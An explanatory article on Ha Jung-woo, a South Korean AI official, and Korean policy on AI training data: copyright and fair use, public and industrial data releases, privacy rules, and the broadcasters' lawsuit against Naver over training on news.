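# Ha Jung-woo on AI training data, copyright and public data access

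## Who is Ha Jung-woo, and what limits the data available to Korean AI developers?

Ha Jung-woo (하정우) is a South Korean computer scientist who led AI research at Naver, the country's dominant internet company, before moving into government. Since 31 August 2026 he has been standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which is chaired by the president and sets and coordinates AI policy. Much of that policy concerns training data, the text, images, sound or records that AI models learn from. Korean developers want more of it than they can lawfully or practically get. Government agencies hold some, rights holders (authors, publishers, broadcasters and others who own copyrights) control much more, and factories have know-how that nobody has written down yet.

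### Career

Ha received his doctorate from Seoul National University in 2015 and joined Naver the same year. According to a speaker's profile from the university, he began leading the company's Clova AI research group in 2017 and its AI Lab in October 2020. Naver released HyperCLOVA, a large language model specialised in Korean, in May 2021. The Korea Times (2025) reports that Ha led the development and commercialisation of the company's Korean model. By April 2024 he headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, according to his lecture slides *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (2024).

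Ha advised the government on data well before he worked for it. The university profile lists him as a member of the Public Data Strategy Committee, under the prime minister, from May 2020. On 2 September 2022, President Yoon Suk-yeol launched the Digital Platform Government Committee, an advisory body whose four main tasks included fully opening government data. Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* names Ha, who then worked for a company that needed such data, as chair of the committee's AI and data subcommittee.

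President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha senior presidential secretary for AI, a new post under the chief of staff for policy, on 15 June 2025. Digital Today reported that Lee approved Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026. Ha ran in the parliamentary by-election in Busan on 3 June and lost. Four months after leaving, he returned to government as vice chair, a post of ministerial rank.

### What the two posts allow him to do

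On his first day as vice chair, Ha told reporters how his two posts differ (최 and 안, 2026, *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*). He said the presidential AI office is clearly a staff organisation, which plans national agendas, then coordinates and supports the ministries that carry them out. The committee, where ministers sit with private experts, executes, above all on large projects that no single ministry could manage. When a reporter asked what means the committee has, Ha said that the government's evaluation of ministries now covers their work on AI, and that the committee reviews AI spending and gives an opinion on it, although the budget ministry decides.

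장 (2026), however, in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, assigned execution to the science ministry and medium- and long-term strategy to the committee. 김 (2026), in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "전략 넘어 성과"…취임 첫날 실행 시동*, reported that Ha also said disputes between ministries would go to a council of their chief AI officers. But under the committee's Korea AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028 (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026), the senior presidential secretary chairs that council. Ha therefore chaired it while it discussed the draft plan in 2025, and gave up the chair when he left the presidential office. He described the plan in The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo, Chief AI Officer, Interview with Asia Business Daily* as "a roadmap with concrete schedules and tasks" for each ministry.

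Ha can influence access to data but cannot order it. An evaluation could count against a ministry that keeps its records closed, and a budget opinion could help or hurt a project to collect data. But he cannot release another ministry's records, and only the National Assembly can amend the Copyright Act. He can try to influence how AI laws are drafted. On 6 November 2026, at its first full meeting under Ha, the committee adopted a framework for ministries to follow when they write or revise laws touching AI. Ha counted 477 AI bills in the current Assembly, a monthly rate more than four times that of the previous Assembly, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026).

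### How training copies text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. In training, a program feeds the model a passage and has it compute a probability for every token that might come next. If the model gave the actual next token probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is small. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process for each passage in the training data.

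According to Ha's slides, that collection contains hundreds of billions to trillions of words. He compares pre-training on it to making stock, where quantity matters. The next stage, which he compares to cooking, uses a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of good examples from a particular field. Developers then adjust the model using feedback from users.

Training produces a set of parameters rather than an archive of articles, though a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Most of the copying happens while the developer prepares the data and trains the model. The computer needs a copy of a sentence to calculate the model's error on it, so the developer must download the sentence, clean it, split it into tokens, store it and run it through the model, often more than once. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a survey of Korean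 law by attorneys at the firm Lee & Ko, that these steps may infringe the rights of reproduction and transmission.

Developers do not deny that they make copies. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, argued to the Korea Copyright Commission that the copies serve only to extract facts, patterns and trends, which copyright does not protect, and that the public never sees them. This is a reason for excusing the copying, so the next question is whether an exception in the Copyright Act permits it.

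### What restricts each supply

Public agencies' reports and photographs can be copyrighted, and their licences may require attribution or forbid commercial use or alteration. On 28 January 2026 the culture ministry added two licence types to ease these restrictions. "Type 0" lets anyone use a work for training without conditions, and the "AI type" permits use for AI training only. The Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met* describes both. Neither licence gives developers access to records that an agency has not published, and privacy law applies separately to records about identifiable people.

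By default, developers need the owner's permission to train on privately held copyrighted works. Park and colleagues explain that a developer who trains without permission or an applicable exception risks injunctions, damages and criminal penalties. The same risks apply to text on open websites. Depending on the circumstances, crawling a site can also infringe database rights, breach unfair competition law or count as unlawful intrusion into a network.

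Most factory know-how is not yet data, because the experienced workers who have it have never recorded it. Ha told reporters on 31 August that several ministries fund projects to turn this tacit knowledge into data, and that the committee should connect those projects. He also said that skilled workers at smaller regional firms are growing old. Once the knowledge is recorded, a developer who collects and trains on a company's trade secrets without authority may be liable for misappropriation.

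### The fair use clause

Korean copyright law contains a list of specific exceptions and, since December 2011, a general one. This is Article 35-5, the fair use clause. It permits a use that does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and does not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use qualifies. The law firm Shin & Kim's *｢생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 “공정이용” 안내서」 발간* (2026) sets out how they bear on AI training, following a guide that the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published on 26 February 2026:

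1. Purpose and character of the use. A purpose different from that of the original work helps the developer. Profit counts against it, and a court may also consider whether the developer used pirated copies or got round copy protection.
2. Type of work. Factual works leave more room for fair use than novels, films or music, and unpublished works leave less than published ones.
3. Amount taken. Copying a whole work weighs against fair use, but less so if the purpose required the whole.
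4. Effect on the market, including markets that are reasonably likely to develop. Lost sales matter here, and so do lost opportunities to license the work.

Under the guide, neither a commercial purpose nor the use of automated crawling rules out fair use by itself.

Suppose a company copies every entry of an online encyclopaedia to train a chatbot, for which it charges. The purpose is new but commercial. The entries are factual, which helps the company's case. It copied all of them in full, though incomplete text would hardly have worked for training. Readers may now ask the chatbot instead of visiting the encyclopaedia, and the publisher might have sold the company a training licence if asked. The clause gives these considerations no fixed weights, so two competent lawyers could reach different conclusions.

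The licensing point is the hardest of them. If a lost licence fee counts as harm to the market, almost all unlicensed training does harm. But a market in training licences exists only to the extent that developers believe they must pay, and whether they must is the question in dispute. CCIA answers the concern about lost sales by arguing that hidden copies cannot substitute for the original, but that does not address lost licence fees. CCIA also relies on American scholars' reading of American cases, which Korean judges are free to ignore.

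The guide did not settle the matter either. Its examples are hypothetical, and Digital Today reported that they are not authoritative interpretations by the ministry or the Commission. (The National AI Strategy Committee helped review the guide, but Lim Mun-young was its vice chair then, and Ha was still at the presidential office.) Courts decide each case on its facts, so a developer may learn whether it was allowed to train a model only after paying for the training. A copyright owner may have to sue to find out whether the use was lawful, perhaps without knowing whether the work was in the training data. Korean broadcasters have sued Naver over such use.

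A text and data mining exception lets anyone copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission if certain conditions are met, commonly that the developer had lawful access to the work and the owner has not given notice of opting out. Legislators balance the competing interests in advance, so a developer can check the conditions before copying anything. The rule is clearer for owners too, but it weakens their bargaining position because they lose the power to refuse, or keep it only by opting out. South Korea has no such exception. Members of the Assembly have introduced several bills to create one, but none had become law when Park and colleagues wrote. The Action Plan's "use first, pay later" proposal takes another approach, dropping the need for prior permission but keeping payment.

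### Why he wants Korean models at all

These limits on data would matter less if Korean companies could rely on renting American models. Ha has given two reasons why they should not, and addressing them requires rather different data.

The older one is cultural. His April 2024 slides describe a loop in which a model trained mostly on English-language material shows Korean users slanted content, and those users then produce the data for later models. His example is the name "Sea of Japan" for what Koreans call the East Sea. He repeated the point that August in an interview with Yoo (2024) for the regulatory news service MLex, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*. He said AI is "basically a projection of certain values" and that the values come from the data. Naver called the remedy sovereign AI, meaning a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure,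 data, workforce and business networks. Ha thought South Korea had started early but was about to lose its place, because France, Germany, Japan and Canada were offering support worth billions of dollars while Korean investment stayed small.

The claim that a model takes on the slant of its sources is plausible, but Ha gave no measurements to support it in the interview, and Naver was then selling sovereign AI to countries such as Saudi Arabia. He also advised the government to pass narrower laws promoting AI before a comprehensive basic act. By November 2026 South Korea had its AI Basic Act, and Ha put it at the centre of the committee's legislative framework.

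In August 2026, Ha warned that US export controls on AI models could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. The United States had placed one in June on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In his answers to 최 and 안, Ha addressed whether Korea could instead use foreign models that their developers publish openly. He said that anyone satisfied with those models has no need to build a frontier model, but that a gap in access to intelligence becomes a gap in nearly every industry. The strength of this argument depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, and on whether a Korean model would trail by less. Ha wanted a review of whether the national foundation model project, which funds Korean teams to build large general-purpose models, was still the right way to close the gap.

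Ha has come to talk about sovereign AI as a matter of access, for which Korean text is one input among several, rather than as a cultural concern that more Korean text would address. On 2 September 2026 he told a forum at the National Assembly that sovereign AI is not only a matter of training a model on a lot of Korean so that it understands Korean culture. 최 (2026), in *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*, reported that he defined it more widely, as a country developing the capabilities it can, from electricity to applications, and filling the gaps with foreign partners on its own initiative. He still included data, alongside memory chips and computing infrastructure, but the data he asked for was factory workers' experience, which developers cannot collect from the open internet.

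## What public and industrial data does he want opened to AI developers?

Ha has said more about factory data than about government records. Although he sat for years on committees that worked on opening public data, he does not appear to have said publicly which records agencies should release, in what file formats, on what terms of use, or how personal information should be treated. Those details come from the Korea AI Action Plan, which is the committee's text rather than his own.

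### Ha's requests up to 2025

In April 2024 Ha still chaired the government's AI and data subcommittee and also led a task force on large-scale AI for the public sector, according to his slides from that month. He does not request government data in the text of the slides, but he did want data from companies. He noted that developers need to work with partners in a field such as finance when they adapt a general model to it. He also listed uses for generative AI in manufacturing, including predictive maintenance, quality control and supply chains. The slides also advertise Naver Cloud's services to such partners, so he was speaking as a vendor as well as a government adviser.

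Ha wrote the book "AI War 2.0" with Han Sang-gi of the firm TechFrontier while Ha was still at Naver Cloud, and it came out after his appointment as presidential secretary in June 2025. None of the proposals reported in Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* concerns opening data. They include 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030, a national superintelligence institute and a defence AI fund. But the book's main complaint, that nobody in government had authority over AI from planning through to budgets, applies to data too. Ha argued that a ministry without such authority could not direct the others, and that presidential secretaries are only assistants.

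He then held such a post for several months. As presidential secretary he was the national chief AI officer, and he also temporarily served as national chief data officer, a role meant to oversee the standards, quality and sharing of data across government. In the Action Plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회 called this arrangement a stopgap, because no law gave the data role any powers and the two jobs need different expertise. On 10 February 2026 the government gave the data role to the head of the national data agency, formerly the statistics office.

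### What the Action Plan requires of ministries

The committee found public data hard to use even where agencies had already released it. About 200 data platforms existed, and the portal that was supposed to connect them suffered from weak standards and out-of-date entries. Responsibility was split among several laws and four separate policy and dispute bodies. These are the plan's main recommendations on public data:

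| Data | Lead ministry | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index of public and private datasets | Science | Build and run a national integrated data platform | End of 2026 |
| Training data made with government money | Science | Propose a law requiring its registration on the AI Hub site | Mid-2026 |
| Government data | Interior | Draft amendments making machine-readable formats compulsory | Mid-2026 |
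| Court rulings | Justice | Work out what publication at American or British levels would require | March 2026 |
| Property register | Justice | Assess real-time release, including side effects | End of 2026 |
| Medical records | Health | Plan how to combine public data with private hospitals' data | Mid-2026 |
| Publicly funded research data | Science | Set national standards for description and quality | End of 2027 |

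Most of these tasks end in a plan, a bill or an assessment, so a ministry could meet its deadline without releasing any data. The integrated platform will show developers where a dataset is, but they must still get it from its holder. The rule on government-funded training data is stronger, because the budget ministry is to write it into its spending guidelines by the end of 2026 and apply it to every project from 2027, even if the law has not passed. The rule exempts sensitive and proprietary data.

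The committee gave its fullest reasons for opening court rulings and the property register, which developers could use to build AI legal and property services. It argued that fraud against tenants flourishes because records of ownership and mortgages are kept separate from records of leases, and that a model with access to both could identify landlords whose debts put a tenant's deposit at risk. But the justice ministry does not control either set of records alone and has to settle the matter with the courts' administration.

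The government has made some progress on file formats. South Korean agencies have long written documents in HWP, a domestic word processor's format whose closed structure makes it hard for AI systems to extract text and other contents. While Lim Moon-young was vice chair, Digital Today reported that the committee and two ministries had decided to restrict HWP attachments in stages on the channels agencies use to distribute documents, with the open format HWPX as the alternative. The committee's data subcommittee had raised the problem. OpenAI had recently said that ChatGPT would read HWP files, but the government believed the structural limits remained. The restriction makes future documents easier to use, but existing HWP files would still have to be converted.

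### The August 2026 release

The largest data release so far came from the national foundation model project. On 27 August 2026 the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) announced they were opening 29 datasets on AI Hub, as 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*. The datasets hold about 35.44 million items, or an estimated 1.56 trillion tokens. Five teams had built them during the project's first evaluation stage with 15 billion won from the 2025 budget. Ha was between his two government posts at the time of the release.

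The law firm's summary, Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026), lists what each team contributed:

- Upstage: about 1 trillion tokens for pre-training and 500,000 items for later training.
- Naver Cloud: 2.34 million public videos and 520,000 broadcast videos, with 15.5 million texts and 12 million spoken questions and answers based on them.
- SK Telecom: difficult multi-step reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law, speech and images, and about 10,000 items for testing whether a model breaks Korean law or offends widely held Korean values.
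- NC AI: seven datasets based on material such as manufacturing documents and recorded calls from citizens to public offices.
- LG AI Research: more than 170,000 video clips of over 50 kinds of housework, filmed in 50 Korean homes and labelled for objects, posture and context.

The two headline totals therefore describe different things. Upstage supplied nearly two thirds of the tokens, and Naver Cloud about 86% of the items.

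The teams had agreed to open at least half of the data they built with this money. NIA and the Telecommunications Technology Association received all of the data, checked its quality, screened it for personal information and harmful content, and removed material whose licences did not allow release. Four teams then opened everything that remained, while LG AI Research opened a statistically selected portion above the required minimum. Any South Korean citizen can download most of the data for free, but users must apply to work with some sets inside a secure online environment. Shin & Kim advise companies to check each set's terms on commercial use and redistribution, because a set that is free to download may not permit either.

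According to the announcement, this is in theory enough data to train a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters. The figure matches a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter:

1.56 trillion tokens ÷ 20 tokens per parameter = 78 billion parameters

The rule dates from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. A larger model needs more calculation for every token, so developers must trade size against data, and the researchers found the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. They did not count the computing needed to run the model after training. A company that expects millions of users does better to train a smaller model on more data. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Ha added to his slides the morning after its release in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200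 per parameter. At that ratio, the Korean data would be enough for a model of about 7 billion parameters.

The project's newer models make the comparison harder. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) gives their total sizes as 250 to 750 billion parameters, of which each model activates only 13 to 37 billion when it answers. Applied to total parameters, the old rule implies that the largest model, from LG AI Research, needs 15 trillion tokens, almost ten times the release. Counting only active parameters lowers the requirement to 0.74 trillion, which the release covers twice over. The rule was not made for such models, and neither answer is reliable. The tokens are also not interchangeable, since descriptions of video clips cannot replace books or program code in training a language model. The ministry's claim is best read as an indication of volume. The release helps a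 start-up that cannot build its own collection, but a team trying to match the best foreign models would need much more.

The ministry is also buying exam-style problems, specialist textbooks and recorded lectures for the project's teams to share. 강 (2026) reports in *독자 AI 모델에 87억 규모 '교재' 투입…문제·전공책에 강의영상까지* that the total for 2026 is 8.7 billion won, split into two equal rounds. The ministry plans to open the data that teams build in the second evaluation stage as well, after similar checks.

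### Why Ha turned to factories

Ha made his clearest statement on industrial data while he was out of office. On 18 July 2026, he told company executives at a forum in Jeju that memory chips and manufacturers' data gave South Korea two strong advantages in a race led by large technology companies. 조 reported that Ha said this data was why Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was interested in partnerships with Korean manufacturers.

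The argument depends on what he expects AI developers to sell. In September he described data centres as factories that turn electricity and data into tokens, which can be text or instructions that move a robot. According to 최, he wanted South Korea to supply such tokens to shipyards and car plants around the world. Records of how Korean workers build ships might give a Korean developer an advantage in that business, which data that anyone can get from the internet would not.

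Some of that knowledge will soon be lost. In his answers to 최 and 안 on 31 August, Ha promised to actively support regional firms in preserving their ageing workers' tacit knowledge, and said that the ministries' recording projects should lead to the use of AI in industry. The workers' age is a stronger reason for haste than competition with other countries, because a company can digitise its machine logs later but cannot record what its workers know after they die.

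LG AI Research's housework videos give an idea of what recording a skill involves: people perform a task many times on camera, and others label each object and movement. Factory skills would be harder to record, because a camera records the angle of a welder's torch but not the sound that made her slow down. Someone would have to add sensors or question her as she works. The Action Plan includes a "data factory" where the industry ministry would collect such data for robots in real plants and mock-ups. It also includes a shared platform for robot data, starting in 2027.

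The committee acknowledged in the plan that firms do not share data with one another because they fear leaks of trade secrets. It asked the science ministry to offer tax credits, priority use of government computing and extra points in bids for government projects. It also asked the ministry to design a cloud-based "data space" for industrial data that firms keep closed. The industry ministry is to prepare a centre that gives developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) access to real industrial data from 2027.

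If manufacturers' data is a card, its value depends on competitors not having it, and publishing it for everyone would destroy that value. Unlike opening court rulings, Ha's goal here therefore requires controlled access for chosen developers, on terms that manufacturers accept. Manufacturers may prefer a foreign partner, and Nvidia's interest, which Ha cited as proof of the data's value, shows that they have that choice. In his answer on 31 August, Ha did not specify who would own a recording of a worker's skill or whether the worker would be paid for it.

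### The privacy objection

Medical files, court rulings and recorded calls contain information about people who never agreed to its use in AI. In *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) explained that a model can infer a writer's sex or race from unstructured text, retain personal details and disclose them later, or invent false ones. People then struggle to have the information corrected or deleted. Under Korean law, using personal data beyond the purpose its subjects consented to requires fresh consent or another legal basis. Naver's researchers knew that models could disclose personal data, and Ha's slides list a 2023 paper on probing large language models for leaks of private information.

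The usual protection is pseudonymisation, or altering data so that it no longer identifies anyone without additional information. The committee argued in the Action Plan that this can ruin data for training. It said that developers of self-driving cars need real faces, and that researchers cannot properly join a patient's records from several hospitals under the present method. It therefore asked the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, to seek an amendment by the end of 2026. The amendment would let developers train on unaltered personal data in a secure cloud if the regulator approved the project beforehand. The regulator would give its decision within 30 days, or 15 if it had already handled a similar case.

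Some had wanted to go further, to presume that training inside designated safe zones was lawful and review only the finished product. The committee noted that no clear criteria existed for deciding when such training stayed reasonably close to the original consent, and it kept advance approval.

Bills in the National Assembly follow the same approach. According to KLRI, they would require developers to show that altered data would not be adequate, that they had strengthened their safeguards, and that the project served a public or social interest with very little risk of unfair harm to the people concerned. The regulator's decision would replace those people's consent.

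A secure cloud protects the records during training, but developers eventually move the model out of it, along with anything the model has memorised. The regulator's August 2025 guide on generative AI recommends that developers limit memorisation and filter the model's output, which reduces leaks but does not guarantee that none will occur. These measures also do not resolve the objection of a patient who opposes the use itself, however safe it is, and the proposed exemption would remove the need for that patient's consent.

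## Did Naver need permission to train its models on news articles?

No court has decided yet. Naver acknowledges training AI models on news articles and says its contracts with publishers allowed it to. Three broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, say they agreed only to let Naver show their news on its site. The Seoul Central District Court will rule on their lawsuit on 4 February 2027. Ha led Naver's AI Lab when the company built the first of the disputed models, but he is not a party to the case.

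### What Naver disclosed

Naver's researchers described the data for their first large model in some detail. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, reported that HyperCLOVA had a corpus of 561.8 billion tokens, 97% of it Korean:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Online communities | 83.3 | 15% |
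| News | 73.8 | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| Naver's question-and-answer site | 27.3 | 5% |
| Public datasets from the national language institute | 6.0 | 1% |
| English and Japanese Wikipedia | 5.2 | 1% |
| Other | 51.5 | 9% |

*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) describes the news as online articles on Naver's own portal. For that paper, researchers trained separate models on different parts of the corpus, including the news. The language institute's datasets contained another 3.2 billion tokens of news.

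Kim and colleagues wrote that they gathered all available text, including content from outside partners, "with no violation of legal issues". The broadcasters dispute that this was legal. Two details of the method make it harder to prove which articles Naver used. First, the researchers drew training text from the corpus at random, and the versions of the model they offered through HyperCLOVA Studio had trained on 300 billion tokens, a little over half of the corpus. An article could therefore be in the corpus without having been used to train a particular version, although Naver would still have copied it. Second, the researchers removed routine parts of news articles, such as the first line and the closing note of affiliation, so the remaining text may not show which outlet published it.

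Naver disclosed less about HyperCLOVA X, which it launched in August 2023. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) divides the training data into equal thirds of Korean, other languages (mainly English) and program code, but describes its origin only as "various sources". A description on Futurium, a European Commission website, mentions blogs, community posts and answers that Naver had accumulated with its users' consent. That consent would not cover a broadcaster's articles. According to The Asia Business Daily's *For the Coexistence of K-AI and Content*, Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said at the launch that "news content is indeed the highest quality data", a statement that supports publishers' case for being paid.

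### The publishers' objections

The newspaper association wrote to Naver and to politicians around the time of the launch, asking them to respect its members' copyright. In December 2023 the Korean Broadcasters Association, which has 39 members, notified Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and other companies that they must negotiate payment before training on its members' news. The notice also covered the members' other audio and video, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Inevitable Has Happened*. The broadcasters' association then asked Naver twice for compensation and for measures to prevent further use.

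It also wanted to know what data Naver had trained on and how the company had obtained it. Naver refused, saying that the types and contents of its training data were corporate assets and technical know-how. But in 2021 its researchers had published the types of data used for HyperCLOVA and the token count for each, so Naver's case for keeping those broad categories secret is weak. It has a stronger case for withholding a list of individual sources, which might help a competitor build a similar corpus. Publishers, however, need such a list to work out what each could charge.

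On 28 December 2023 the newspaper association took the matter to the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition regulator. Lee (2025), in *Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations*, reported that the association asked for contract terms guaranteeing payment and for an order making Naver disclose its use of news. The association filed a formal complaint in April 2025. *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage*, an OECD collection of Korean press reports, shows that the association also objected in the complaint to news summaries and distorted source attribution in Naver's AI search. Naver replied that it did not use news without consent. The Commission enforces competition law, so it could order Naver to change its terms without deciding whether the training infringed copyright.

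The three broadcasters instead sued Naver in January 2025 for copyright infringement and unfair competition, seeking damages and a ban on training with their articles.

### Did the contracts cover AI training?

Naver's main defence is Article 8(3) of its content partnership terms, which lets it use information from publishers to improve its services and do research for new ones. It may do this work alone or jointly, or outsource it with the publisher's prior consent. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Faces Lawsuit for Unauthorized Use of Articles by AI*, a Naver official contrasted this with foreign companies such as Google, which he said had trained on news without any terms. The broadcasters' association answered that a content partnership mainly means posting news on Naver's site and does not extend to AI training.

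The clause's wording helps Naver because it covers well more than posting articles, and building a language model is easy to describe as research for a new service. But Naver later offered its models to other businesses, and a court could find that a right to do research does not include a right to sell the result. The outsourcing rule might also matter, because a subsidiary, Naver Cloud, built HyperCLOVA X. Whether that required consent would depend on how the contracts treat subsidiaries.

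The court may also ask what the parties had in mind when they agreed to the terms. On 18 August 2026, Naver told the court that it had informed the broadcasters in 2018 and 2020 of its plans to develop AI models with their news. Yoo (2026) reported in *Naver's pre-ChatGPT AI disclosures disputed in South Korean copyright trial* that the broadcasters deny Naver informed them adequately. They argue that today's generative AI emerged only years after their agreements.

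The broadcasters' argument is more convincing for 2018 than for 2020. In 2018 a broadcaster that heard about AI plans might reasonably have expected better search or article recommendations. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and the following year Naver released HyperCLOVA, which it patterned on GPT-3. A notice from 2020 could therefore have described something close to what Naver built, so its exact wording matters. Even a clear notice would not amount to consent unless the contract already allowed the new use or the broadcasters accepted it.

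Naver changed its terms in 2023 and says it has not trained on news without publishers' consent since then. Its official dated the change to June, but Kim Gwang-hyun, head of its search and data platform division, told a parliamentary audit in October 2025 that it was May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver* (2025). The broadcasters can argue that the revision suggests the old terms were inadequate, though Naver can answer that a company may promise its partners more than the law requires. The promise covers only new training, so a model trained on news before the change retains what it learned.

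### If the contracts do not cover it

Naver would then have to rely on fair use, which it has also claimed. The factual nature of news favours Naver under that clause, while Naver's commercial purpose and any loss of licensing income count against it. An IT lawyer who spoke anonymously to The Asia Business Daily in 2023 thought the defence would fail, because developers sell AI answers for profit and those answers replace demand for the original works.

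Naver has since given publishers evidence that a licensing market exists. In April 2025, three months after the broadcasters sued, it signed an agreement with the media group Brilliant Korea that lets it develop AI products with the group's news (Yoo, 2025, *Naver signs content-use deal with South Korean media group for AI training*). The broadcasters can argue that Naver could have sought such an agreement with them before it trained HyperCLOVA. But the deal was a broad partnership signed years after that training, and it does not prove that a market for training licences existed in 2021.

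The broadcasters must also show that copyright protects the articles. Korean law excludes news reports that merely convey facts. A two-line notice of a road accident would probably not be protected, whereas an investigative report, with its own selection of material and phrasing, usually would be. The court raised this exclusion at the first hearing on 18 September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*. Naver complained that it could not defend itself without knowing which articles were at issue. The broadcasters said it was hard to be more specific because the case was so new, and the court told them to try.

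Both sides are partly responsible for this problem. The broadcasters know which articles they supplied to Naver and could separate the original writing from the bare facts, but they cannot know which of those articles are in Naver's corpus because Naver will not tell them.

The unfair competition claim could avoid this difficulty. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean broadcasters challenge Naver in court over AI training* that the claim rests on Naver earning money from AI services that it trained on the broadcasters' content. Korean law prohibits using the results of another company's substantial investment or effort for one's own business in breach of fair commercial practice. A newsroom's output could qualify as such a result even where individual reports have no copyright. But if a court found that the training was fair use and then banned it as unfair competition, developers could hardly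 rely on the copyright exception.

### How much the broadcasters want

The broadcasters first asked for 200 million won each, or 600 million won in total. By the final hearing they put the damage at 41 billion to 47.7 billion won, roughly 70 to 80 times the original total.

*지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the broadcasters based the estimate on their news production costs and on a 2025 study, presented by a Korean management science society, of how to calculate payment for AI's use of news. Production costs show how much the broadcasters invested, which supports the unfair competition claim. But they are a poor measure of loss, because the broadcasters made the news for their viewers and still own it after Naver has copied it. A study of pricing methods comes closer to what Naver would have paid for a licence.

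That is also closer to the legal test. The Copyright Act lets an owner claim the fee it would ordinarily have received for the use, and the court may set a reasonable amount if the loss is hard to prove. But there was hardly an ordinary fee for AI training when Naver built HyperCLOVA, and Naver's later partnership may not establish one either. Kim told the audit that the company provides AI technology to a partner he called Brilliant Company and receives content in return, which does not set a cash price for an article.

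### The final hearing and the ruling

At the ninth and last hearing, on 1 December 2026, the parties argued over the scope of the contract terms, the amount of damages, whether copyright protects the news content, and unfair competition. The broadcasters' lawyer said that anyone who uses another's work must normally pay for it, and asked the court to examine the contract and fair use defences strictly because generative AI is unlike earlier technologies. A representative of one broadcaster said that winning recognition of the news's proper value mattered most. An association that manages the rights of Korean writers and artists submitted an opinion sympathetic to the broadcasters, saying that the outcome could affect all copyright owners.

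The ruling will be the first in South Korea on whether an AI company may train on a media company's work without its permission. Its effect on other developers will depend on the judges' reasoning. If they accept Naver's reading of Article 8(3), they need not decide on fair use, and developers without similar contracts will learn little from the ruling. A finding of fair use would help nearly every developer. If the broadcasters win, the size of the award will matter as much as the principle. An award near their original claim would be a modest cost for a company of Naver's size, but one near 41 billion won would encourage other publishers to sue. The losing side can appeal.

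In February 2026, the same broadcasters sued OpenAI in the same court over the training of ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI also claims fair use. If it had no comparable content agreements with the broadcasters, this case will test the fair use clause more directly.

### Ha's part

The 2021 paper on HyperCLOVA lists Ha among more than 30 authors and gives his affiliations as Naver Clova and the AI Lab. He had a smaller formal role in HyperCLOVA X, whose technical report lists him as one of three advisory board members and others as research lead and project director. He was still head of Naver's AI Innovation Center when the president appointed him in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025). He was therefore a Naver executive when the broadcasters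 sued and when the newspaper association filed its complaint. None of this establishes that he chose to use news articles or dealt with their publishers.

Ha does not appear to have commented publicly, either at Naver or in government, on news as training data, payment to publishers or the lawsuit. The closest he came was in the 2021 paper, where he and his co-authors stated that the data was collected legally. The arguments about contracts, notices and fair use came from Naver.

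His move into government raises a question about conflicts of interest, even though the publishers' complaints described here concern Naver's conduct rather than his. The committee he now helps to run wants to ease the rules on training data, and it reviews spending on AI projects for which Naver can compete. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo Shares Thoughts on Joining the Presidential Office*, he said that he had weighed his pay and the value of his shares against what he could create as the nation's AI chief, and that the public post mattered more. This explains why he took the job, but not how he handles decisions that affect his former employer. South Korean ethics law generally requires senior officials to sell larger holdings connected with their duties or put them in a blind trust, but neither step would remove any loyalty to a former employer.

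Easier access to training data would also benefit Naver's Korean competitors, such as LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, so Ha's support for it would not by itself show favouritism. A law that excused past training would benefit Naver in particular, because it is the Korean developer facing a claim of more than 40 billion won.

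## Should AI developers be able to train on copyrighted works without asking first?

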